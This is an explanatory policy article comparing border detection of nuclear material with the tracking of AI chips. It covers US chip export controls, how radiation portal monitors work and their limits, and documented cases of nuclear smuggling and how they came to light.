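# Why nuclear material is easier to detect at borders than AI chips, and how chips might be tracked instead

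## The claim that AI chips are harder to find than uranium

AI chips are processors built for training and running large artificial intelligence models. Most are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that Nvidia, now the leading supplier, developed for computer games. GPUs suit AI models because they carry out huge numbers of calculations at once. Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The kinds relevant to weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium processed until at least a fifth of it is the isotope uranium-235, compared with less than one per cent in natural uranium.

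Governments restrict trade in both uranium and AI chips, and smugglers move both. In 2024, a group of AI policy researchers remarked that chips would be harder to catch at a border because they are not radioactive. The remark is only one sentence in an appendix, but it matters because it supports proposals to give chips an artificial means of being found.

AI chips usually cross borders inside something larger: AI servers, the data-centre computers that often hold eight chips each. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that smuggling into China was happening, he spoke of "computers" with Nvidia chips in them, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

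Governments control fissile material and AI chips for different reasons. Fissile material is the hardest ingredient of a nuclear weapon to make, so restricting access to it goes most of the way toward preventing someone from building a bomb. AI chips have far more uses, nearly all of them civilian. The United States restricts them because the same processors that run a shopping site's recommendations can also train advanced models for an army.

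### US export controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for certain advanced chips bound for China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). It later tightened the limits, and in January 2025 it extended licensing worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration shelved that rule four months later. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, this left Chinese firms free to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia.

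Nvidia's H200 then became a partial exception. It belongs to the Hopper generation, two generations behind the company's leading Rubin chips. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The following month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began to judge applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and they may not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, and a third party in the United States must test the chips. Since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, the chips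 must enter the United States before going to China, and a 25% tariff applies when they enter.

Approvals far exceeded deliveries. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a figure that a congressional committee disclosed in November (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was part of the obstacle because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that a limited number were entering under China's own import licences,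 while most of each buyer's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers. Nvidia had sold them $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but did not say how much of that came from the H200. Kress gave no reason for the halt, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that she did not say whether it was permanent. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), published on 3 December, mentions no restart. In it, Huang, who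 has since returned as Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will do that anyway, and that American chips would give it a boost in the years before it succeeds.

A broader BIS rule took effect two days after Kress's announcement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or preapproved parties. It also covers chips bound for a data centre in any country that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Two identical servers shipped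 from the same warehouse to the same city can therefore differ in whether their export is lawful, depending on who will rent time on them.

Rules like these depend on somebody noticing diversion, the movement of goods from their approved user or destination to an unapproved one. It often happens through transshipment, in which goods reach their final destination by way of a third country. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the Senate, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

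### Where the comparison with uranium comes from

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can influence the course of AI by governing "compute", meaning computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The paper also considers compute suited to regulation because it is "detectable", since large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. "Detectable" here refers to a working data centre. The paper discusses chips in shipment only in its first appendix.

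Appendix A compares making AI with making nuclear fuel. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into yellowcake concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into low or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lesser or greater capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and both have stages that an outsider could monitor. Sastry and colleagues find this encouraging. States have kept nuclear weapons from spreading widely with measures that the appendix likens to accounting: records of who makes nuclear material, where it goes, and how its holders use and dispose of it. Export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) help keep those records accurate. Similar measures might track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre.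 Chips look easier to track in one respect, since some steps in chip production have a single company, while the sensitive nuclear goods on the international control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

The appendix then lists where the analogy fails, including that the "nonradioactivity of compute" makes chips harder to detect than nuclear material at ports and other border crossings. It extends the point to inspections, noting that many efforts to track nuclear material rely on the link between the radiation inspectors measure and the precise properties of uranium and plutonium. Radiation differs from one isotope to another, so a good enough instrument can identify the material as well as detect it. Inspectors can't use this method on chips because chips aren't radioactive.

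Neither sentence comes with a measurement or a citation. Sastry and colleagues discuss another weakness of the analogy at greater length. Anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), whereas published knowledge of bomb design has seldom been enough to produce a bomb. The sentence about ports compares chips with uranium, but a footnote likens a single chip to a centrifuge (the spinning machine that enriches uranium) and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because a chip does the processing and data is what gets processed.

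Baker (2023) examines the nuclear record in more detail in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check the declarations by measuring on site. Monitors enforce bans on nuclear tests with a network of 300 sensor stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion. Uranium enrichment also releases microscopic particles that settle on nearby surfaces, which inspectors can wipe with cloths for laboratory analysis. Training an AI model leaves no obvious physical traces like these.

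Even so, Baker is fairly hopeful. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation consists largely of building mechanisms onto the chips and inspecting them to confirm the mechanisms are present and intact. His optimism therefore depends on engineers adding to chips a kind of evidence that uranium gives off by itself.

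### Detection, identification and tracking

"Harder to find" can mean harder to detect, identify or track, and the appendix moves between these meanings within a few lines. *Detection* is noticing that something of interest may be present, *identification* is establishing what it is, and *tracking* is knowing where a particular known item is over time. For example, hearing a buzz in a heap of coats is detection, because the source might be a phone or an electric toothbrush. Digging it out and seeing that it is a phone is identification. If the phone's owner has been following its position on a map, that is tracking.

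Tracking can succeed where detection would fail, provided that somebody registered the item beforehand and it still reports its position. Detection requires no preparation, but it reveals only that something is present at that place and time.

Radiation portal monitors, which are fixed detectors that vehicles and containers pass through, detect nuclear material. Identification means working out which material set off the monitor. Declarations, serial numbers and inspections amount to tracking, or as close to it as periodic checks can come. Sastry and colleagues' claim about ports concerns detection, while their sentence about matching emissions to uranium and plutonium concerns identification. The measures they suggest borrowing for chips (unique identifiers, tamper protection and supply chain monitoring) belong mostly to tracking.

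Tracking has its own weakness, because records cover only what somebody has declared. Baker reports that an earlier version of the IAEA's system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The weapons programmes it missed all ended before they produced a weapon, because outsiders discovered them or governments gave them up. But Iraq came close enough that states greatly strengthened the inspections afterwards.

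### The argument in four premises

It takes four premises to get from "chips are not radioactive" to "chips need some added means of being found." Sastry and colleagues, who did not write their remark as a formal argument, give roughly the first half of these in the appendix.

1. Fissile material emits radiation that border instruments can register. The claim is about what happens in practice, with real cargo and real packaging, as well as about physics.
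2. A switched-off AI chip emits nothing comparable. Smuggled chips travel without power, so whatever heat or radio noise a chip gives off at work is absent in transit.
3. No other property that border instruments can sense separates a smuggled chip from lawful goods. Radiation is one *signature*, a physical property that an instrument can measure from outside and that sets an object apart from others. Shape, density and weight are candidates as well. For the argument to go through, all of them have to fail, either because a server looks like other electronics or because a smuggled server looks like a licensed one.
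4. What officers miss at the border is hard to find later. If investigators could easily locate the chips in a warehouse or a data centre abroad, a miss at the port would cost little.

Anyone who wants to know where AI chips go must therefore add something to them. This could be a mark, such as a tamper-evident seal or tag, or a record, such as a register of each chip's identity, owner and declared location. It could also be a signal that the chip sends once it is running, which would let somebody else check where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location tracking compulsory for advanced processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

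That conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about fissile material. If portal monitors turned out to miss a great deal of uranium, chips would be no easier to find and the case for marking them would be just as strong. The finding would only undermine the comparison and the assumption that border detection is an advantage nuclear control has over chip control. The practical case depends on the other three premises, and would be weaker if any of them were false. For instance, if inspectors could identify a smuggled server in an X-ray image, customs services might do better to buy scanners than to wait for new chips.

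## How border monitors detect radiation

The first premise depends on how atomic nuclei behave. All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but their number of neutrons can vary, and each variant is an isotope. Some isotopes have unstable nuclei, which eventually emit particles or energy and turn into something else. Nobody can stop this process, so a lump of plutonium radiates just as much in a sealed crate on a ship as on a laboratory bench.

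Uranium and plutonium decay mainly by emitting alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop, so most of their radiation never leaves the crate. Gamma rays and neutrons travel much further, and border monitors count both.

### Gamma rays and neutrons

Gamma rays are the same kind of radiation as visible light, but far more energetic. A nucleus that has just decayed often has surplus energy, which it releases as a gamma ray. Because a nucleus can hold only certain amounts of energy, each isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies, called lines. The strongest line of uranium-235 is at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy). Caesium-137, which many industrial gauges contain, has its main line at 662 keV, and potassium-40, found in bananas, at 1,461 keV. The inspectors Sastry and colleagues mention can identify a material by using an instrument that measures energy accurately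 enough to tell these isotopes apart.

Some heavy nuclei split on their own, a process called spontaneous fission, and each split usually releases two or three neutrons. Very little ordinary cargo emits neutrons, so even a small excess is suspicious.

Plutonium is far easier to find this way than HEU. A gram of the isotope plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 neutrons a second. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with around 6% plutonium-240. A kilogram of it therefore emits about 60,000 neutrons a second, while a kilogram of weapons-grade HEU metal emits about one.

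That leaves gamma rays as the main way to detect HEU. A gram of uranium-235 emits some 43,000 of them a second at 186 keV, but uranium is so dense that it absorbs most of them. Few gamma rays emitted more than a millimetre below the surface escape. Packaging can block many of the rest. A millimetre of lead absorbs about three-quarters of gamma rays at this energy.

Some HEU contains an impurity that makes it easier to detect. Scientific American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling* explains that most American and Russian HEU was made from uranium that had already been in a reactor, where it picked up traces of uranium-232. Less than one part per billion is enough to produce an identifiable signal. The decay of uranium-232 leads to a gamma ray at 2,614 keV, and a millimetre of lead stops only about 5% of these rays. Uranium that has never been in a reactor lacks this impurity, so two pieces of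 HEU with the same enrichment can differ in how easy they are to detect.

### From the portal to the handheld detector

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates the monitors at American ports of entry. Each system has sensor panels on opposite sides of a lane, according to *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general. The gamma panels are large slabs of plastic that flash faintly when a gamma ray deposits energy in them, and a light sensor counts the flashes. The neutron panels typically hold gas-filled tubes that produce an electrical pulse when the gas captures a neutron.

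Plastic suits portal monitors because manufacturers can make big panels of it cheaply, and a big panel catches more radiation. But plastic measures gamma-ray energies imprecisely. A portal can detect that more gamma rays than usual are coming from a truck and can roughly separate high energies from low ones, but it can't pick out the specific energies that identify an isotope.

Before a container truck reaches the lane, the monitor measures the background, which is the radiation that reaches its panels from the ground, surrounding buildings and outer space. It keeps counting as the truck rolls slowly between the panels. If the count goes over a set threshold, the monitor sounds an alarm and an officer directs the truck to a separate area for secondary inspection. Otherwise, the truck carries on.

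There the officer uses a handheld detector to find out what is radiating. *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says some trucks first go through a second portal to confirm the alarm. The handheld detector usually contains a crystal, which is much smaller than the portal's plastic panels but far better at measuring the energy of gamma rays. The device records how many gamma rays arrive at each energy, and its software compares the pattern with those of known isotopes. Officers can also carry handheld monitors into a container to get closer to the source, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

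CBP's procedures require officers to identify the material or device that caused each confirmed alarm and judge whether it is a threat. DHS OIG lists the threats as nuclear weapons, material that could fuel them, industrial or medical isotopes, and any radiation strong enough to be hazardous. Officers can release a truck if its potassium line matches paperwork listing fertiliser. If a load declared as furniture shows a uranium-235 line, they hold the container and can seize what they find inside.

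The work is split this way because the portal must screen every vehicle in seconds, while an officer with a handheld device can spend several minutes on each of the few that raise an alarm.

DHS once tried to combine the two stages. In 2006 it announced plans to buy hundreds of "advanced spectroscopic portals", which would measure gamma-ray energies as vehicles drove through. The hardware alone would have cost more than $1 billion, and in October 2007 the department postponed certifying the machines after software problems, according to Scientific American. DHS was still testing them in 2009, hoping to reduce both missed threats and innocent alarms (GAO, 2009).

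### Counting against the background

Radioactive decay is random, so a monitor's count varies even when the lane is empty. A monitor that averages 1,000 background counts in a given time might register 970 on one occasion and 1,040 on the next. The alarm threshold has to be set above these ordinary fluctuations.

When events happen independently at a steady average rate, the typical size of those fluctuations, called the standard deviation, is the square root of the expected count. For 1,000 counts, that is about 32. An operator who wants very few alarms from chance alone might set the threshold five standard deviations above the background, at about 1,158. The following table, whose inputs are all invented for illustration, shows what happens when different sources pass through.

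| Counts added by the source | Expected total | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | less than one in a million |
| 50 | 1,050 | about one in 2,000 |
| 158 | 1,158 | about half |
| 300 | 1,300 | more than 99.99% |

The monitor can't distinguish the 50 counts added by the source from a chance fluctuation in background radiation, so the truck almost always goes through. Detection therefore depends on the background as well as on the source.

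The signal weakens quickly with distance because radiation spreads out in all directions. Doubling the distance to a small source leaves a quarter as much radiation reaching the panel each second. The source that added 300 counts would then add 75 in the same time and set off the alarm in less than one in a hundred passes. A standard container is wide enough that something at its centre is more than two metres from the panels on either side.

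Detection also depends on the truck's speed. If the truck drives through twice as fast, the monitor collects half as many counts from both the background and the source. The background falls to 500 counts, and the alarm threshold, set five standard deviations above the background, falls to about 612. The source adds 150 counts instead of 300, for an expected total of 650. The monitor now misses the source about once in 15 passes, compared with fewer than once in 10,000 at the original speed.

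Material between the source and the panel can also absorb radiation. If cargo absorbs half the radiation from the original source, 150 counts remain to add to the background of 1,000, and the chance of an alarm drops to about 40%. Dense metals are good at stopping gamma rays, while water and plastics are better at slowing and absorbing neutrons. A lead box that blocks most of a source's gamma rays may let nearly all its neutrons through, which is another reason plutonium is easier to detect than HEU.

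An operator could lower the threshold to catch weaker sources, but according to GAO, a more sensitive setting makes background radiation more likely to set off the alarm. At three standard deviations, the threshold in the example would be about 1,095, and chance alone would trip the alarm for roughly one harmless container in 700. More than 20 million containers pass through American ports in a year, so that setting would produce nearly 30,000 of these false alarms.

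### Nuisance alarms

Harmless cargo that emits radiation is a bigger problem than random fluctuations. It causes nuisance alarms, in which the monitor correctly detects radiation but the source is not a threat. Tile and granite can contain natural uranium and thorium, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) explains. Ceramics and fertilisers also set monitors off, and Scientific American adds bananas, brazil nuts, potatoes, cat litter and aircraft parts to the list. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these alarms, but the monitor would also miss weaker threats.

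In 2016 GAO found that U.S. ports had hundreds of thousands of nuisance alarms a year, while more than 100 million vehicles and more than 20 million containers passed through them. The alarms amounted to less than 1% of the traffic but were unevenly spread, and Scientific American reported as many as several hundred false alarms a day at certain sites.

Fissile material is so rare in commerce that almost every alarm has an innocent cause, even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one container in a million holds plutonium, that the monitor always detects it, and that 1% of harmless containers also trigger an alarm. Out of a million containers, about 10,000 would trigger an alarm, and only one of those would hold plutonium. If officers could only unpack all 10,000 or let them all through, they would soon start ignoring the alarm.

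Officers can also use a handheld detector to identify the source without unloading the container, usually in minutes. This makes the first test practical even if it raises thousands of false alarms for every real threat it detects.

Between 2014 and early 2016, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which calibrates the monitors for CBP, changed their settings at 26 major seaports and 16 land crossings. Operators had previously used much the same settings everywhere and relied mainly on the total amount of radiation. The laboratory gave more weight to the radiation's energy, which even plastic panels can measure roughly, and tuned each monitor to the cargo that passes through it. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at the seaports and 44% at the land crossings.

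In total, the changes eliminated more than 230,000 alarms and 57,000 hours of work a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm. CBP could move 88 officers to other duties. The laboratory also says that the monitors became better at detecting threats. If so, the new settings avoided the trade-off between sensitivity and nuisance alarms, because a monitor that uses information about energy can improve on both. However, the evidence comes from the laboratory that designed the changes, and its announcement includes a figure for the fall in alarms but none for the gain in detection.

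CBP later reduced nuisance alarms further by adding a machine-learning program to at least 60 seaport monitors. Officials told GAO that these alarms had fallen tenfold at one port.

New hardware has been less successful. DHS expected replacement monitors to cut nuisance alarms by up to 99%, which would have let officers supervise several lanes from one room. In tests, the replacements produced more nuisance alarms than the old monitors. By then, CBP and DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which was buying the machines, had agreed to accept a nuisance alarm rate nearly double that of the existing fleet.

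CBP officials told GAO that this would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning per monitor per day, which they considered unacceptable. They blamed requirements to detect threats they thought improbable. CWMD denied that those requirements had caused the programme's delays and pointed out that CBP had approved the requirements.

### How many monitors there are and what they cost

DHS began installing radiation detectors at ports of entry in October 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By December 2005 it had installed 670 portal monitors, according to GAO, and was behind schedule on a plan for more than 3,000, a number it never came close to reaching. In 2016 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory put the fleet at about 1,300, while GAO put it at nearly 1,400. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) also reported that the machines could last until at least 2030. DHS OIG counted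 1,250 systems in October 2020 at seaports, land crossings, airports and international mail facilities.

Even so, the monitors cover nearly all containers that arrive by sea. DHS OIG's *United States Customs and Border Protection's Radiation Portal Monitors at Seaports* (2013) counts 444 monitors at seaports, enough to screen every container at the 22 busiest. Those 22 ports handled 98% of all container shipments in an earlier count, according to FreightWaves' *CBP launches air cargo radiation detection program*. National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that CBP typically inspects just 3% of containers more closely when they arrive.

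In the 2024 fiscal year, 13 million commercial vehicles and 3.6 million rail containers entered the United States through land ports, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025). CBP is installing large X-ray scanners at these ports to look for drugs, but the scanners can interfere with the radiation monitors. Partly for that reason, CBP had installed only 50 of the 150 large scanners it bought between 2020 and 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. DHS tested a fix for the interference at a factory in December 2025 and planned to try it at a large southwestern port by the end of 2026. If it works, CBP expects to start deploying it in 2028, GAO says.

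A monitor can be switched on but not working properly. CBP requires officers to check that each monitor responds to radiation, but DHS OIG found that some ports had left this check out of their local procedures. The monitors have no built-in way to alert operators when they fail, and their panels degrade over time. CBP examined 1,095 panels in 2018 and replaced the worst, but it had not examined them again by the time of the audit. DHS complained that the auditors had ignored the programme's achievements, but it accepted both recommendations. CBP had already told ports in January 2021 to add the missing checks.

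The existing fleet is fairly cheap to run. CBP spent about $43 million on maintenance from fiscal year 2018 to 2020, or about $11,000 a year for each of the 1,250 systems. CWMD spent another $68 million over the same period on moving, retiring and improving monitors. New machines cost far more. In 2020 DHS estimated that the replacement programme would cost $255 million to $293 million over its lifetime for 216 planned monitors, or more than $1 million each.

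Recent budgets suggest a modest programme. The 2026 fiscal year request included $13.9 million for replacement monitors, according to *The Trade Perspective*, a summary by the consultancy CT Strategies. CWMD had also planned a later, modular generation of monitors but suspended the project, according to HSToday's *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program*. The office has since closed. Congress spread its work across DHS through the 2026 spending law, and the portal monitors and their staff moved to CBP (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* lists the administration's 2027 requests of $36 million to buy large radiation detection systems and $4 million to support the portal monitors.

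The United States also pays for detection abroad, to help officials find nuclear material before it reaches an American harbour. In 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, launched the Megaports Initiative to give foreign ports radiation detectors, training and technical support. That work continues under the Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence Program. CBP also places its own inspectors in 61 foreign ports through the Container Security Initiative. They check shipping records for more than 80% of containers bound for the United States by sea, but less than 1% of containers go through an imaging scanner before loading, the National Academies found.

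A 2007 law would have gone much further by requiring every container bound for the United States to pass through both imaging and radiation equipment before being loaded onto a ship. Successive homeland security secretaries have waived the requirement every two years. The price of the scans may not be the main obstacle. The National Academies cites a 2010 simulation, based on the movements of more than 900,000 containers at two large terminals, in which a charge of $15 per container could pay for scanning every container on arrival at the terminal. Inspecting only selected containers would cost an average of $110 each, because by the time customs officials choose one, it is usually in a stack and dockworkers have to move the containers on top of it.

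## Nuclear goods that radiation monitors miss

A portal monitor detects only goods that radiate strongly enough to stand out from background radiation. Plutonium usually does, but highly enriched uranium often doesn't, and unused enrichment machines emit no radiation. Smugglers can also cross a border where there is no monitor. Those who know about the monitors have a reason to exploit these gaps, so the hard cases matter more than the easy ones in judging how detectable nuclear goods are.

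### The depleted uranium tests

Private researchers can't ship HEU to test whether port monitors detect it, so Thomas Cochran and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, used depleted uranium. Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has extracted much of the uranium-235. It is unsuitable for a weapon, but chemically almost identical to HEU, and it also gives off only weak radiation.

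In Scientific American, Cochran and his coauthor describe two tests they ran with ABC News. NRDC prepared a shielded cylinder of depleted uranium, and the journalists hid it among ordinary goods in a commercial shipping container, which arrived at an East Coast port in the summer of 2002. The journalists repeated the test at a West Coast port a year later. Both times, customs officials selected the container for extra screening but released it with the uranium still inside. After the second broadcast, customs seized the cylinder, and Cochran spent several months on an air-travel watch list.

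Officials had singled out the right container, so the screening itself failed. But the first test is weak evidence about portal monitors, because DHS had not yet begun to install them. In July 2002 GAO reported that customs officers relied mainly on radiation pagers, small detectors worn on a belt. Energy Department officials regarded the pagers as personal safety devices and said they were not designed to detect weapons-usable material. By the second test, officers also had a gamma-ray imaging system. Cochran and McKinzie write that all the sensors they describe were present and that none detected the uranium, but they do not make clear whether the container passed through a portal monitor.

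DHS replied that inspectors would have identified and intercepted the cylinder if it had been HEU. Cochran and McKinzie agree that bare HEU emits more radiation than bare depleted uranium, but they also calculated the radiation from both materials behind shielding at various distances. Shielding absorbs most of HEU's gamma rays, but depleted uranium emits some at higher energies, and more of those get through. Even behind light shielding, HEU without uranium-232 gave a weaker signal than depleted uranium, and HEU with a relatively large trace of uranium-232 gave about the same signal. They conclude that a portal monitor could not have distinguished either material from background radiation.

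That calculation answers the department's objection in theory, but it was checked against only two shipments of a substitute material. NRDC was also arguing that Congress should spend less on new detectors and more on securing HEU where it is stored. The article gives no measurements to support the department's claim, so readers can't compare the two sides' figures. Both tests also took place before Pacific Northwest National Laboratory retuned the monitors.

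### Shielding and X-ray images

Portal monitors are passive, so they detect only radiation that reaches them, and shielding can block it. The National Academies reported in 2024 that stand-alone portals installed abroad under American programmes can't detect shielded radiological material. For plutonium, detection depends partly on the equipment. The Energy Department told GAO in 2002 that its monitors abroad were more sensitive to plutonium and HEU than the monitors other American agencies had installed, which had little or no ability to detect shielded plutonium.

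Customs services therefore pair radiation monitors with X-ray or gamma-ray imaging. A shield that blocks enough gamma rays to defeat the monitor has to be dense, and dense objects stand out in an image. Fissile material also stands out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*.

The National Academies uses this to argue for scanning every container. To get radioactive material past a monitor undetected, a smuggler would have to pack it with enough heavy metal to hide it. If the monitor detects no radiation and the scanner finds no such metal, a computer could clear the container without involving an officer. The vast majority of containers have neither, so officers would have few left to examine.

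A radiation monitor and an imaging machine together are much better than a monitor alone, but somebody still has to interpret the image, which shows shape and density. Plenty of lawful cargo, such as engines and machine tools, is also dense. Customs had imaging equipment at the second depleted uranium test and still released the container. Most containers that arrive by sea pass only through a radiation monitor.

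The monitors at American ports are still passive, but engineers have also tried to make uranium easier to detect with active systems. These fire low-energy neutrons into a container, which cause any fissile material to emit a distinctive burst of gamma rays. Lawrence Livermore unveiled a prototype in 2007 and claimed it could find lightly shielded uranium with few false alarms. Cochran and McKinzie thought the approach promising but expensive, and expected shippers and the public to worry about irradiated cargo, even though the doses are very low and the radiation fades within an hour.

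### GAO's covert border crossings

Detecting radiation doesn't stop a shipment if the officer accepts a false explanation for the radiation. GAO demonstrated this in a covert test reported in 2006. Its investigators posed as employees of a fictitious company and bought a small quantity of radioactive sources from a commercial supplier that wasn't legally required to ask why they wanted them. Two teams then drove sources into the United States at the same time, one across the northern border and one across the southern. According to GAO's *Border Security*, an outside expert had advised on how much material would be enough for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with conventional explosives.

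The portal monitors correctly sounded alarms at both crossings. Officers sent the vehicles to secondary inspection and followed most of CBP's procedures. The investigators then showed them a counterfeit bill of lading (the shipping document that describes a cargo) and a counterfeit Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence. GAO found that the inspectors never questioned either document, and the two teams entered the country with enough material between them for two dirty bombs.

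The sources were not fissile material, so the test doesn't show whether the monitors would have found HEU, but it does show a weakness that better detectors would not fix. Portal monitors work best against goods that nobody may lawfully carry in a truck. Companies lawfully ship radioactive sources every day, and a legal shipment gives the same reading as a smuggled one. The officers detected the material and could identify it, but its legality depended on a document, and they either had no reliable way to check it or did not use one.

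### Smuggling between the ports of entry

Monitors can only screen traffic that passes through them. The National Academies found that efforts to detect radioactive and nuclear material entering the United States remain almost exclusively at official ports of entry, although criminal and terrorist organisations also move other goods across the border elsewhere. Much of the land between official crossings is remote and rugged, with very few law enforcement officers, and a small group or even one person could carry material relevant to a weapon across it. The report suggests that terrorists might prefer this to commercial freight because the material would never leave their possession.

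Portals can't monitor the whole border, since each one needs a lane that traffic has to use. The National Academies recommends giving federal, state, local and tribal officers nuclear detection training and access to specialised equipment, and sharing more intelligence with other countries. Those officers already look for drugs and people between the crossings, and their best chance of finding nuclear material might come when they stop somebody for another reason.

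Corruption can also help smugglers get past the monitors. *100 Grams (and Counting…)* (Bronner, 2008) investigates the 2006 seizure of weapons-grade HEU in Georgia, the former Soviet republic. The smugglers had avoided radiation detectors on the Russian border with help from a relative who had retired from the customs service. They reached the capital, Tbilisi, with about 100 grams of HEU, which their Russian supplier carried in plastic bags.

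Police caught them in a sting. An undercover officer posed as the middleman for a wealthy buyer, and one of the smugglers gave him a sample, which a laboratory found to be almost 90% enriched. The group wanted $1 million for the rest. The police brought no money to the meeting, so the smugglers became suspicious and left, but officers caught up with them later. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear security researcher who wrote the preface, concluded that radiation detection "did not work" in this case and "old-fashioned police work" did.

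### How known HEU and plutonium cases came to light

One case could be an exception, but earlier cases followed much the same pattern. In 2002, GAO listed 20 incidents since 1992 involving HEU or plutonium and recorded how authorities found the material in each.

| How the material came to light | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Police investigation | 17 |
| Search by customs officers at a border | 1 |
| Possibly radiation equipment at a border, together with police work | 1 |
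| Test that revealed radioactive contamination | 1 |

Luck played a large part in some of the seizures attributed to police investigation. In 1992 Russian police arrested an engineer on suspicion of stealing equipment from his institute, and only then discovered that he had also taken 1.5 kilograms of HEU. Lithuanian investigators were pursuing smuggled beryllium, a metal with both civilian and nuclear uses, when they found that some of it was contaminated with HEU, possibly without the smugglers' knowledge. In Prague in 1994, an anonymous tip led police to 2.7 kilograms of HEU that the sellers had hidden for about six months while they searched for a buyer. The same year, German police posing as buyers intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium at Munich airport.

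Radiation detectors did not contribute to the one clear seizure at a border. In 1999 a Bulgarian customs officer thought a driver fitted the profile of a smuggler and found a document describing uranium among his papers. The driver's offer of a bribe prompted a thorough search of the car, and the officer found a vial of HEU in a shielded container. Radiation equipment may have contributed to a seizure in Georgia the following year. GAO cites a report that smugglers had possibly set off a monitor when they entered from Russia, and that police then followed them to the coast and arrested them.

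More recent figures come from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which records cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material has escaped official control. The latest factsheet, from March 2026, lists 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use. Of the rest, 1,120 had unknown intent and 3,147 were probably unrelated to either, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Just 14% of incidents involved nuclear material of any kind, including natural uranium. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved only grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994.

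These totals don't show how each case was discovered. An older factsheet, IAEA (2019), gives some indication because it divides the HEU and plutonium cases by intent. Excluding small plutonium sources in items such as smoke detectors, it lists 33 incidents with HEU and four with plutonium up to the end of 2018. Of the HEU incidents, 12 involved trafficking or malicious use, three were of unknown intent, and 18 had no apparent connection with trafficking. Some of the HEU was found in scrap metal.

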